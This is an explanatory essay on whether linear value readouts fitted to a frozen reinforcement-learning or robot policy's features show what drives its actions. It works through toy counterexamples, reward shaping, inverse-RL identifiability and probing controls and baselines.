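# Do value readouts on a policy's frozen features show what drives its decisions?

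## What a value readout is and what it might tell us

In reinforcement learning and robotics, a policy is a trained network that chooses an agent's actions based on what the agent observes. It processes each observation through a series of layers, and the activations at a chosen layer are its features. Researchers can freeze the network, so that it no longer changes, and train a small extra model, called a value readout, to predict from these features how well things will turn out for the agent. Some readouts predict well, but this does not by itself show that the policy makes the same assessment or bases its choices on it, because features can hold a great deal of information that does not affect what the policy does.

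### Reward, return and value

An agent in reinforcement learning acts in steps and receives a number, the reward, after each one. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, define value through the return, which is the sum of the rewards still to come:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here γ is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The value of a state s under a policy π is the average return of an agent that starts in s and follows π. The value of an action a is the average return of an agent that takes a first and follows π afterwards:

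$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[G_t \mid S_t = s], \qquad Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[G_t \mid S_t = s, A_t = a].$$

If a commuter loses one point for every minute on the way home, with no discounting, value is the expected travel time with a minus sign. The motorway takes 20 minutes on average and the back roads take 25, so Q is −20 for the motorway and −25 for the back roads. If the commuter takes the motorway four days out of five, V at the office door is −21. Sutton and Barto use the same kind of reward in a toy problem about a car that has to get up a hill.

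Now suppose the commuter always takes the motorway. The commuter might compare the two travel times every evening, or might turn left out of the car park from habit without comparing anything. V and Q are the same either way, and a passenger with a traffic app could predict the arrival time equally well. Like that passenger, a value readout could predict the outcome whether or not the policy compares values when it chooses an action.

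### How to make a readout

*What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical method. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements.

1. Run the frozen policy through many episodes, failures included, and record them. Zhang and colleagues worked from 1,400 recorded attempts at tabletop tasks, some successful and some not, which came to 311,719 frames.
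2. Pass every observation through the network and store the features at one or more layers.
3. Label each state with what happened later. In a successful attempt of T steps, the state at step t received the label 0.99 to the power T−1−t, which climbs to 1 at the last step. Every state of a failed attempt received 0.
4. Fit the head. Theirs was a ridge regression, a weighted sum of the features with a penalty on large weights. The fitting changes only the head's weights, and no learning signal reaches the policy.
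5. Test the head on episodes it has not seen. Neighbouring frames look almost alike, so a random split by frame would put near-copies of the test data into the training data. Zhang and colleagues therefore held out whole demonstrations and, in a stricter test, whole tasks.

For Pi0.5, a robot policy from the company Physical Intelligence, the best readout accounted for 74% of the variance in the labels on new demonstrations of familiar tasks and 55% on unfamiliar tasks.

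The third step determines what "value" means, and research groups define it differently. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, studied language models that shop on a simulated website. For each candidate click on a given page, they let the model continue 40 times and averaged the final rewards, which gives a direct estimate of Q under the model's own policy. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, labelled each moment of a demonstration with the fraction of the demonstration remaining. This fraction is a reasonable stand-in for value as long as the demonstrations succeed.

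In all of these designs, the researcher supplies the standard of value, and fitting moves the readout towards the true values. If the policy has its own evaluation and that evaluation is wrong, a head fitted to real outcomes will learn to correct the policy's errors wherever the features permit, so its estimates will be more accurate than the policy's own.

One alternative is to fit values to choices instead of outcomes. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this with inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for scores such that an agent drawn to high-scoring states would have made the recorded choices. Each score was a weighted sum of a language model's activations as the model moved through a small grid world. With four moves available, the fitted scores predicted the model's move on held-out data 29.2% of the time from activations before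 it reasoned in text, and 45.2% from activations afterwards. Scores of this kind can reproduce an agent's mistakes. However, the method finds values by assuming they are linked to actions, so it cannot also provide independent evidence of that link.

### Three claims that one accurate readout may seem to support

The weakest claim is that the features contain information about value (the content claim). Value is then called decodable, meaning that a probe, a small model trained to predict a property from frozen features, can predict it on new examples. Held-out accuracy tests this directly. A readout that did no better than a guess from elapsed time or the name of the task would count against the claim. A failed linear readout is weaker evidence than it looks, because the information may be there in another format. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review spanning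 neuroscience, philosophy and computer science, makes this point about decoding in general. It distinguishes internal states that carry information, states that carry it in a form some later stage could use, and states that later stages do use, and it places linear decoding in the middle group.

The stronger evaluation claim is that the policy computes its own evaluation, meaning that some stage of the network turns the observation into an estimate of how good the prospects are, given the goal. A readout can be accurate even if the policy has no such stage. An image of an almost open drawer is strong evidence about whether an attempt to open it will succeed, so the head can do the evaluation itself from features that only describe the drawer.

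In the study by Zhang and colleagues, readouts on features from CLIP and DINOv2, general-purpose image models that were never trained to choose actions, accounted for 51% of the variance on unfamiliar tasks, compared with 55% for Pi0.5. A random projection, which has learned nothing, reached 39%. A readout can therefore achieve most of Pi0.5's score without using a policy's features. This does not refute the evaluation claim, but it removes most of the support the score seemed to give it.

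A more targeted test is to change the goal while keeping the scene fixed. Bhardwaj and colleagues call a property strongly decodable if a probe stays accurate, without retraining, when the inputs that the property depends on change. Their example is a probe for the height of the object that the robot has to pick up. If the instruction switches from a red mug to a blue bowl, the probe's output should switch to the bowl's height. Similarly, if a value readout gives the same number for every instruction, it is measuring something about the scene and is poor evidence that the policy evaluates progress towards the instructed goal.

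Most people want to know whether the evaluation determines the action. To make this control claim precise, we say that a policy *uses* the value content of its features if changing only that content changes the action in the way the content predicts. For example, suppose the features imply that Q is higher for going left than for going right. If we edit them to reverse that order and change nothing else, a policy that uses the content will shift towards going right.

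Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* proposes a similar test: reduce the information about a property that later layers decode from the activations, leave the activations otherwise unchanged, and see whether the output gets worse. The definition above asks for slightly more, that the change move the action in a predicted direction, because almost any kind of damage can make the output worse.

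The word "alone" sets a condition that is hard to meet in practice, as Harding also discusses. One set of activations carries many properties at once, so an edit aimed at value may also alter the apparent position of an obstacle. Readouts of V have a further problem. Raising V, or raising Q by the same amount for every action, doesn't change which action is best, so even a policy that relied completely on its values would act as before. The definition therefore gives a clear prediction only where the readout ranks actions, or where some other account specifies how behaviour should vary with the value.

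Two kinds of observation would count against the control claim. One is an edit that reverses the value content but leaves the action unchanged, or changes it no more than a random edit of the same size does. The other is readout-policy disagreement, where the value estimate favours one action and the policy chooses another. Disagreement is harder to interpret because it counts against control only if the readout has captured the policy's own evaluation. If the readout has captured the researcher's standard of value instead, disagreement may only show that the policy ranks actions differently from that standard.

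The control claim implies the evaluation claim, but not vice versa, since one can easily build networks in which a property can be decoded perfectly but has no effect on the output.

### Where value enters different systems

Before any experiment is run, the plausibility of the control claim depends a good deal on how the system was designed and trained. Some systems use an explicit value estimate to choose actions, while others compute one only during training or not at all.

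Actor-critic training falls in between, with a value head, the critic, that learns alongside the policy. The algorithm computes the advantage, roughly the reward obtained minus the value the critic predicted, and makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. PPO (proximal policy optimization) is a common version that also limits how far a single update can move the policy. GRPO, a method common in language model training, drops the critic. It samples several answers to the same prompt and subtracts their average reward from the reward of each (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026, *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*).

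| System | Value estimate during training | Role of that estimate when the agent acts |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy Q-learning | Q for each action | Selects the action: the agent takes the one with the highest Q |
| Search with a value network | V for positions | Helps select the action: the search compares the positions that moves lead to |
| Actor-critic (PPO) | V, from the critic | None: it shaped the policy earlier, through the advantage |
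| GRPO | Average reward of a group of samples | None |
| Imitation learning | None | None |

A greedy Q-learning agent chooses the action with the highest Q output, so those outputs drive its decisions by construction, and no readout is needed to show this. A policy trained with PPO can run with its critic deleted. Training the critic may have put value information in layers it shares with the policy, but the policy need not act on that information. The policy and critic can also disagree, as they did in an agent trained on the video game CoinRun.

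Imitation learning is the clearest test case for a value readout because the training objective only rewards matching a demonstrator's actions. Zhang and colleagues point out that computing a VLA's loss never requires an estimate of reward or success. Any value information in its features must therefore have another source, such as earlier training on images and text, or the fact that the state of a task affects both the next action and the outcome. The network might still evaluate actions internally, since working out which action is best is one way to copy a skilled demonstrator. But the objective doesn't require this, so the claim that it happens needs stronger evidence than it would for a system that computes values in order to act.

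### Frozen readouts and co-trained heads

A critic and a frozen readout can have exactly the same form, such as one linear layer on the same features, but they differ in which weights their training can change. A frozen readout's gradients, the signals used to adjust each weight to reduce the error, stop at the head. Gradients from a critic, or from an auxiliary head that predicts some other useful quantity, may continue into the trunk, the part of the network that the head shares with the policy, and reshape the features to make the prediction easier.

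Larchenko's *Learning to Fold* (2026) describes a co-trained robot policy that folds garments with two arms and placed first of 62 teams in the simulation round of a 2026 competition. One head estimates the probability that the current attempt will succeed, and others estimate how much of the fold is complete and how far apart key points of the garment are. Gradients from all of these heads flow into the vision-language backbone, but the image encoder below it stays frozen. The losses for these heads have small weights, 0.05 for success against 1.0 for the actions, so that they don't dominate training. If someone later froze this policy and found that success could be decoded from its backbone, that would be unsurprising, because training had pushed the backbone to encode it. The same finding in a policy trained purely by imitation would need another explanation.

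Besides affecting this policy through the shared layers, the success estimate is used to compute the advantages that determine which recorded actions the policy trains on most. A value estimate can influence training through advantages without being a co-trained head in the usual sense. Choi and colleagues fit a linear regression to a language model's hidden states while the model is still learning, and subtract its predictions, instead of a critic's, from the rewards. Their probe uses activations that the policy has already computed, much as a frozen readout does, but it also helps to shape the policy, which keeps changing as it trains.

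### Why people want readouts

Monitoring is the least demanding use of a value readout because it requires only the content claim. Bhardwaj and colleagues built a detector that compares the probe's estimate of how much of a task remains with the amount expected from the elapsed time. Halfway through the usual duration, half the task should remain. If the probe's estimate is 0.8, the robot has probably stalled, and the system flags the run once the gap passes a threshold. The detector was competitive with existing methods, even though adding the readout direction (the direction along which predicted progress changes fastest) to the features failed to steer the policy.

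A readout can also be used to choose among actions. Zhang and colleagues sampled 16 candidate movements from the frozen policy, played the first five actions of each in a simulator, and picked a candidate based partly on the readout's score for the resulting scene and partly on the simulator's own signals of reward and success. *PAWN* (2026), a drone policy that follows verbal directions, has a built-in progress head for this purpose. The policy generates several action sequences and executes the one with the highest predicted progress. Both systems use value to select an action, but the selection happens outside the part of the network that proposes the actions, so better results do not show how that part arrived at its proposals.

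Better results do not guarantee that the scores are accurate. Larchenko ranked candidate movements with a head that predicts how much a given movement will change the chance of success. Its predictions had effectively zero correlation with actual outcomes in every experiment, yet runs that chose among two or three candidates consistently beat runs with one. Larchenko guesses that the choice matters only at rare moments when the candidates differ greatly.

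Explaining an agent's behaviour is the most ambitious use of a value readout, and the differences between the claims matter most here. Luo and colleagues began with agents that get stuck in loops, repeating a poor move after they have observed enough to favour a better one. If a readout on the agent's own features ranks the better move first, missing information is probably not the cause of the failure. This diagnosis requires only the content claim. Saying that the agent had judged the other move to be better requires the evaluation claim. An ordinary explanation, that the agent made a move because it expected the move to turn out well, holds only if the agent's evaluation determined what it did.

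## What can be settled by argument alone

A network small enough to check by hand can separate the content claim from the control claim. It also shows how a steering experiment can make an unused value look like the basis of a decision.

### A policy that reads one feature of two

Suppose a policy's last layer has two features, h₁ and h₂. The policy goes right when h₁ is above 0 and left otherwise, and the true value of the state is h₂. For a delivery robot at a fork, h₁ might represent which path is clear, and h₂ how far the battery charge is above average. Success depends only on the charge. Nothing later in the network uses h₂, so the policy doesn't use value, and any method that indicates it does is wrong.

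If the two features vary independently across the recorded states, a linear readout fitted to value has weights (0, 1), apart from slight shrinkage from the ridge penalty. It predicts value as well as possible. Steering along the readout direction changes only h₂, but the action depends only on h₁, so steering at any strength leaves the action unchanged. This counterexample proves that a readout's accuracy cannot establish the control claim.

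Now suppose that h₁ = h₂ in every recorded state, because the recordings happen to pair a charged battery with a clear path on the right. Any two weights that add up to 1 now fit the labels perfectly, including (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.3, 0.7). Ridge regression chooses among them by minimising

$$\sum_i (w_1 h_{1,i} + w_2 h_{2,i} - h_{2,i})^2 + \lambda (w_1^2 + w_2^2).$$

For a given sum of weights, the penalty is smallest when the weights are equal. The solution is w₁ = w₂ = S/(2S + λ), where S is the sum of either feature's squared values. With S = 100 and λ = 1, both weights are 0.4975.

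Steering along (0.5, 0.5) moves h₁ as well as h₂, so a large enough push changes the action. The change is also what one would expect if value drove the policy. In the recordings the robot goes right exactly when the value is positive, and pushing the predicted value down makes it go left. An experimenter would have an accurate readout and a successful intervention, even though the policy does not use h₂.

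The state h = (1, −1), where the features disagree, exposes the difference:

| At h = (1, −1) | Readout (0, 1) | Readout (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| True value | −1 | −1 |
| Predicted value | −1 | 0 |
| Action before steering | Right | Right |
| Features after subtracting 3 × the readout direction | (1, −4) | (−0.5, −2.5) |
| Action after steering | Right | Left |

On the recordings with h₁ = h₂, both readouts make practically the same predictions, so a test set held out from those recordings would not distinguish them. Only states with h₁ ≠ h₂ can distinguish them. Without a ridge penalty, adding a single such state with an exact label to the training data would restore the weights (0, 1).

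This can happen even when the features aren't identical. If their correlation is 0.99 and λ is 1% of S, ridge regression gives weights of about (0.25, 0.75), and steering along that direction still moves h₁. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove a related result for max-margin classifiers, which place the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the nearest examples. Even when a concept's own features suffice for perfect accuracy, such a classifier will put weight on a correlated feature if that feature helps to separate the examples nearest the boundary. The extra weight widens the margin, which training maximises, even though accuracy doesn't improve.

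Erasure has the same problem. If we remove the direction (0.5, 0.5) from the features, h₁ becomes (h₁ − h₂)/2. The policy now goes right when h₁ exceeds h₂, so at (1, 3) it switches from right to left. The erasure makes the action depend on value, which the policy previously ignored. Kumar and colleagues describe the same failure in a classifier that predicts profession without using gender. Projecting out a slanted gender probe mixes the two features and makes the classifier's output depend on gender.

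A direction can also change behaviour by activating a pathway that the network does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) illustrates this with three hidden units. A disconnected unit varies with the input but does not affect the output, a dormant unit does not vary with the input but would affect the output if it moved, and a working unit does both. Suppose their output weights are 0, 2 and 1, and a change of input raises the disconnected and working units by d. Copying the change in the working unit raises the output by d. Copying the change along (1, 1, 0)/√2 instead raises the disconnected and dormant units by d/2 each, which also raises the output by d. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that copying the whole hidden state has exactly the same effect, so the size of the effect does not show that it came through the dormant unit.

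In the robot example h₁ is active, not dormant, but the same check helps in both cases. We remove the part of the direction that later layers ignore and see whether the effect remains. Removing h₂ from (0.5, 0.5) leaves (0.5, 0), which flips the action after the same push, so the value component contributed nothing. We know what later layers ignore here only because we built the network. In a large model, finding that out takes separate experiments. Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found only about 12% overlap between the features that best matched a truth probe's weights in a language model and those that ranked highest for the model's own output.

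### The labels decide which value is read

The researcher's choice of labels determines what counts as the value, which we have so far assumed to be h₂. If h₁ and h₂ vary independently, labels equal to h₁ give the weights (1, 0), labels equal to −h₂ give (0, −1), and labels equal to h₁ + h₂ give (1, 1). Each readout predicts its own labels accurately, and the policy is the same in all three cases.

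When two candidate labels agree on all the fitting data, the researcher cannot tell which one the readout measures. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this perfect aliasing. In his example, a language model is supposed to report a secret bit truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. On ally trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer are identical, so fitting a "truth probe" is the same computation as fitting a "prescribed-answer probe". On rival trials, the two interpretations lead to opposite predictions. A value readout fitted only to a competent policy's successful episodes has a similar weakness, since "this state is good" and "the policy usually reaches this state late in an episode" may be nearly the same label.

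The behaviour of a policy trained by reinforcement learning does not uniquely identify the reward that its developers used, even if one treats that reward as the privileged standard.

Developers often add extra rewards to guide an agent while it learns, a practice called reward shaping. It can go wrong. In a case that Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recounts, an agent learning to ride a bicycle received a reward for riding towards the goal and no penalty for riding away, and it rode in circles. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of shaping that avoids this. The developer assigns any number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state and replaces the reward r for moving from s to s′ with

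$$r' = r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Along any path, the potential added on entering a state cancels the potential subtracted on leaving it, once discounting is taken into account. If the final state has a potential of 0, only −Φ of the starting state remains. Therefore

$$V'(s) = V(s) - \Phi(s), \qquad Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s).$$

Every action in a given state loses the same amount, so the best action stays the best. Klassen notes that the equations hold for any policy, not only an optimal one.

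Take a corridor that runs from A to B to a goal. Entering the goal earns a reward of 1, other moves earn nothing, and γ is 0.9. The value of B is 1, and the value of A, one step further back, is 0.9. Now set Φ(A) = 0.5, Φ(B) = 0.9 and Φ(goal) = 0. The shaped values are 0.4 at A and 0.1 at B, so the order of the two states has reversed. To see that the choices stay the same, let the agent also wait at A or turn back at B, and suppose it acts optimally afterwards:

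| Move | r | r′ | Q | Q′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From A, forward to B | 0 | 0.31 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| From A, wait | 0 | −0.05 | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| From B, forward to the goal | 1 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| From B, back to A | 0 | −0.45 | 0.81 | −0.09 |

Going forward is better by 0.09 at A and by 0.19 at B under both rewards. If we fit one readout to returns under r and another to returns under r′, both can be correct about the same frozen policy yet rank A and B in opposite orders. If we choose Φ = V, every shaped value becomes 0, so a perfect readout would output 0 everywhere.

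The corridor also shows why V alone does not rank actions: it gives each state a single value, whatever the agent does next. Comparing actions also requires the reward for each move and the state it leads to, since Q(s, a) is the average of r + γV(s′). An observer at B who compared only the values of the next states would see 0.9 for A and 0 for the goal, where no further reward is available, and would wrongly recommend turning back. This happens with the original reward, before any shaping. Even an exact readout of V is therefore a poor guide to why a policy preferred one action.

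Inspecting the numbers an agent stores would not remove the ambiguity. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* compares a learner that receives shaped rewards with one that receives the original rewards but starts with its Q-values raised by Φ. Both make the same updates throughout learning, and for a broad class of policies their behaviour is indistinguishable. Yet their stored Q-values always differ by Φ. In the corridor, one learner would end up with a higher value for B and the other with a higher value for A.

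Nor is the freedom limited to a few convenient potentials. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study agents that also earn a bonus, weighted by λ, for keeping their choices random. Take any policy π that gives every action some probability, and any function v of the state. They prove that exactly one reward makes π optimal and v its value function:

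$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')].$$

The terms in v have the form of shaping with Φ = −v. Counting unknowns leads to the same answer. With n states and k actions there are nk unknown rewards, but the probabilities in each state must sum to 1, so the policy gives only n(k − 1) independent numbers. The other n unknowns are the values of the n states.

If we assume that the agent is optimal in this sense, its behaviour carries some information about its values. Its log-probabilities then equal (Q − V)/λ, which gives the differences in Q between actions, up to scale. A policy that always takes the best action reveals less, because we learn which action has the highest value but not by how much, as *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Okcu and colleagues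 used to fit scores to a language model's moves, must therefore add some convention to get a single answer. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, uses a least-squares rule to select one of the rewards compatible with the behaviour.

Cao and colleagues show that one can recover an agent's reward up to a constant by watching it act optimally under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments. This is little help with a frozen policy, because its weights do not change with the environment and we cannot assume that it will act optimally in a new one.

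### Features that preserve the whole observation

The two-feature network stored value as a separate number, but a readout can succeed without one, as with the almost open drawer, because the head can do the evaluation itself. If the chosen layer of a chess policy just stored the board, a head containing an entire chess engine could estimate the chances of winning very well from that layer, even if the policy picked its moves at random.

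Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, put this argument in general terms. They treat probing as a way to estimate mutual information, the amount by which knowing the features R reduces uncertainty about a property T:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R).$$

H(T) is the uncertainty about T, in bits, before R is known, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. If success and failure are equally likely, H(T) is 1 bit. If a readout's predictions then leave an average of 0.3 bits of uncertainty, the features carry at least 0.7 bits about success. A better readout can only raise this lower bound, so Pimentel and colleagues recommend the most accurate probe available, however complex.

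A network computes its features R from the observation O, and processing cannot add information about T, so I(T;R) is at most I(T;O). If different observations always produce different features, one can in principle recover the observation from the features, so I(T;R) is also at least I(T;O), and the two are equal. A strong enough value head can then reconstruct the observation and compute any function of it, including value under any reward. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that a perfect probe yields insights about language but none about the representation. Likewise, a perfect, unrestricted value readout on a policy's features would show how predictable success is from the observation, but nothing about the policy.

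The premise has been proved for standard decoder-only language models. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) shows that, with probability 1 over the random starting weights, such a model gives different prompts different activations at the last token, and that training preserves this. The paper also reports about 5 billion pairwise comparisons among 100,000 prompts, which found no two with the same activations, and an algorithm that recovered exact prompts from the activations at a single layer. It leaves vision and multimodal models as an open problem, so the proof covers text-based agents but not robot policies that process camera images. A layer close to the output of an image-based policy might well discard details that do not affect the next action.

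Even where the premise holds, it concerns only whether information is present, however faintly. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance Nikolaou and colleagues found between the activations for two prompts was 0.001. In a theorem about information, a difference that small matters as much as a large one, but a linear head fitted to a few thousand examples may not pick it up. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) likewise treats efficient computation as the hard part of recovering a prompt, since the answer is already unique.

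Pimentel and colleagues accept that a representation can be informative in another sense, by making a property easy to extract, though they know of no settled way to measure ease. Most value readouts are linear, so their success is not trivial, but it is evidence of how easily value can be extracted from the features. That evidence is useful when a weak head does better on the policy's features than on the raw observation or on features from an unrelated network. Researchers also use control tasks, which check how well the same head can learn arbitrary labels.

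Interventions test what the network does, but they escape this problem only if we restrict what counts as the value content. Suppose we hypothesise that a policy estimates value and goes right when the estimate is positive. To test this, we pick out the part of the activations that supposedly holds the estimate, copy it from a run on one observation into a run on another, and check whether the action changes as the hypothesis predicts. The map that picks out this part may be linear or highly nonlinear.

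Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that any network can be matched to any algorithm if any invertible map is allowed. The proof needs fairly mild assumptions, including that every layer preserves the input and that the network solves the task. In their experiments, nonlinear maps reached 100% accuracy on such tests even with randomly initialised language models, which could not do the task. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only on the fully trained model. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists but not that it will work on new inputs, so held-out tests still provide some evidence. But a flexible enough map can do the computing itself, just as a flexible enough head can, so a causal test of value is informative only if the map is simple.

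### Recovering what an agent expected to happen

Value compresses the future into one number. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, prove that it is impossible in general to recover which outcome an agent was pursuing from Q-values alone.

In an example from Yau and colleagues, an agent moves up or down twice. The first move earns nothing, and the second earns a reward of 2 if it repeats the first or 1 if it doesn't. With no discounting, going up twice and going down twice are both optimal, and each first move has a Q-value of 2. Knowing that the start state has a value of 2 is therefore not enough to infer which path the agent expects to take. Yau and colleagues conclude that no explanation built after training is guaranteed to recover the expected outcome when more than one optimal policy exists.

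The proof supports a narrower conclusion than that. It concerns Q-values, and it shows that the expected path cannot be read from the value alone, which is all that a value readout provides. It also relies on a tie between optimal policies. If going up were worth 2.1, an agent that always takes the best action would go up, and anyone with the full table of Q-values and a model of the environment could trace its path. Two networks with identical Q-values can also have different hidden features. One might represent the upper path while computing its answer of 2, and a probe could find that representation. Yau and colleagues state that they do not try to understand the agent's internal computations, so their theorem does not rule out such a probe.

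Tracing the path forward may not show why an agent made a decision, because its Q-values reflect its training experience and not necessarily what will happen next. One blackjack agent, trained on a small, fixed set of past games, stopped drawing cards early because those games had led it to overestimate the risk of going over 21. A simulation of future games would show the real risk but not why the agent stopped early.

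Their remedy is to record the expected outcomes while the agent learns. Alongside the Q-table, they keep a belief map H(s, a), which holds the discounted number of times the agent expects to pass through each state and action after taking a in s. Each update to Q has a matching update to H:

$$H(s,a) \leftarrow H(s,a) + \alpha\big(\mathbf{1}_{s,a} + \gamma H(s',a^*) - H(s,a)\big).$$

Here α is the learning rate, **1** marks the current state and action, and a* is the action with the highest Q-value in the next state s′. If both tables start at zero, multiplying each expected visit by its reward and summing the products gives exactly Q(s, a) at every stage of learning. In the two-path example, the map for going up eventually contains the two upward moves and the map for going down contains the two downward ones, so the maps differ even though both add up to 2. Yau and colleagues found such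 a case in a simulated taxi task, where the maps for the two best actions showed two different, equally good routes.

The guarantee fails for deep networks because their random starting weights violate the condition that both tables start at zero. The method still gave plausible maps for these networks, but those maps may not match the Q-values. The method also cannot help with a policy that is already trained and frozen. Learning the map does not alter what the agent learns, so the map has no influence on the agent's choices. It explains those choices only because it agrees with the Q-values, which do influence them.

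### When the readout is the driver by construction

Argument alone can establish the control claim in one case, of which greedy Q-learning is an example. A head computes a score q for each action from the features h, and the running system always takes the action with the highest score:

$$a = \arg\max_{a'} q_{a'}(h).$$

If a policy takes the action its head scores highest, any edit that reverses the order of the two highest scores must change the action, whatever else it does. Correlated features cannot mislead us here, because we read the scores from the head that makes the choice. If the head is linear, the difference between two actions' weight vectors is the direction that changes their relative scores fastest. This argument does not cover exploratory moves picked at random or moves that a separate safety filter overrules.

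The condition guarantees that the scores control the action, but not that they are values. The two-feature policy meets it if we write its scores as h₁ for right and −h₁ for left, although the true value is h₂. Q-learning moves each score towards the return that follows the action, so there is good reason to call its scores values, even when they are inaccurate. An imitation-trained policy that takes its highest-scoring action also meets the condition, but its training fits the scores to a demonstrator's choices. We could still write its log-probabilities as (Q − V)/λ, but the theorem of Cao and colleagues shows that this is possible for every policy that gives all actions some probability, so being able to write them this way is not evidence that the policy evaluates anything.

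The guarantee also applies only to the original head. A new head fitted to the last hidden layer of a frozen Q-network may reproduce the original scores on every recorded state and still put weight on features that the original head ignores, as the readout with weights (0.5, 0.5) does.

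## What probing experiments can show, and the controls they need

An accurate readout is not enough to establish the content claim, that the features contain information about value, although we have assumed so until now. A readout can also score well because the head memorised its training data, because value can be read directly from the observation, or because value happens to rise over time. Researchers probing language models met several of these problems between 2018 and 2021, and their controls are still in use, though the networks they studied are obsolete. Neuroscientists met others while looking for value in the brain.

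### How much of the score belongs to the probe

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018. The probes labelled each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. To find out how much a probe could achieve by memorising, Hewitt and Liang built a control task. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, kept it the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe on these labels. "Cat" might become a preposition and "of" an adverb. Grammar is no help with such labels, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label. They then defined

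$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% on the real labels and 92.8% on the random ones, a difference (selectivity) of 4.5 points. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%, a selectivity of 26.0 points. The two did about equally well on the real labels, but the larger probe could have reached most of its score by memorising. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points.

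Pimentel and colleagues criticise selectivity because its control task gives a word the same label in every context, whereas "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. The best solution to the control task is therefore a lookup table, which makes it an odd comparison for a task that depends on context. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probing method that would rank as the least selective of those compared, although the paper's other tests pointed the opposite way. The paper questions the assumption that features cannot help with random labels. Features that make a word easy to recognise also make any labelling by word easy to learn.

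*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes instead to score a probe by the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the features. A probe that needs a complicated rule therefore gets a worse score. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as the answer to the worry about probe capacity.

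Memorisation is less of a concern for most value readouts because they are linear, but a linear probe still predicted 71.2% of Hewitt and Liang's random labels correctly. Their control works because the same words occur in the training and test data, so a probe can reuse the labels it memorised. If we hold out whole episodes and give each episode a random label, no readout can predict the test labels, so the control can't measure memorisation. To adapt it, we have to assign the random labels to something that recurs across episodes, such as the task or the step number.

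### Information that the task never required

A probe can also find information that the network did not need for its training task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, they kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the judgement. They then froze the networks and probed for tense. The probe scored 82.8% on one network trained on the past-tense pairs, against 82.9% on a network trained on an equally large sample with mixed tenses. Guessing would give 50%.

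Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had been trained earlier on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, the score fell to about 63%, still above chance. In an artificial version of the task, networks judged whether two strings began with the same letter, and the experimenters inserted the letter c into half of the strings at random. A probe could still detect which strings contained a c, but it did worse on smaller networks, which suggests that spare capacity lets networks retain irrelevant information.

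The study tested recurrent and bag-of-words networks and left transformers to later work. Its lesson still applies to VLAs, because a VLA usually starts from a pretrained vision-language model, much as those networks started from pretrained word vectors. A sensible control is to fit the same readout to the network as it was before action training. If value is just as decodable from that version, it did not come from learning to act.

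Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews the evidence on whether networks use the properties that probes decode, and finds it mixed. One group found that networks tended to make predictions consistent with properties that were easy to extract. Experiments with amnesic probing, which removes a property from the features, showed that removing a property need not reduce performance much, even if a probe can decode it accurately. Belinkov considers absolute claims about the quality of a representation hard to support, but he accepts relative claims as reasonable, such as that one layer makes a property easier to extract than another does.

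Probes are still useful for monitoring, where it is enough to know what information the features make available to whatever uses them next. Ravichander and colleagues accept that a probe measures this, regardless of how the information got there.

### What to compare the score with

A readout that accounts for 55% of the variance in value has no meaning until we know what something simpler would achieve. Different baselines rule out different explanations:

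| Baseline | What a readout that beats it has shown |
|---|---|
| The average or most common label | The head has learned something |
| Elapsed time and task identity | The features hold more than a clock and a task name |
| The raw observation, with an equally simple head | The network makes value easier to extract |
| A random projection, or an untrained network | Training made a difference |
| A network trained for something else | This network's training made a difference |
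| The same network before policy training | Learning to act made a difference |

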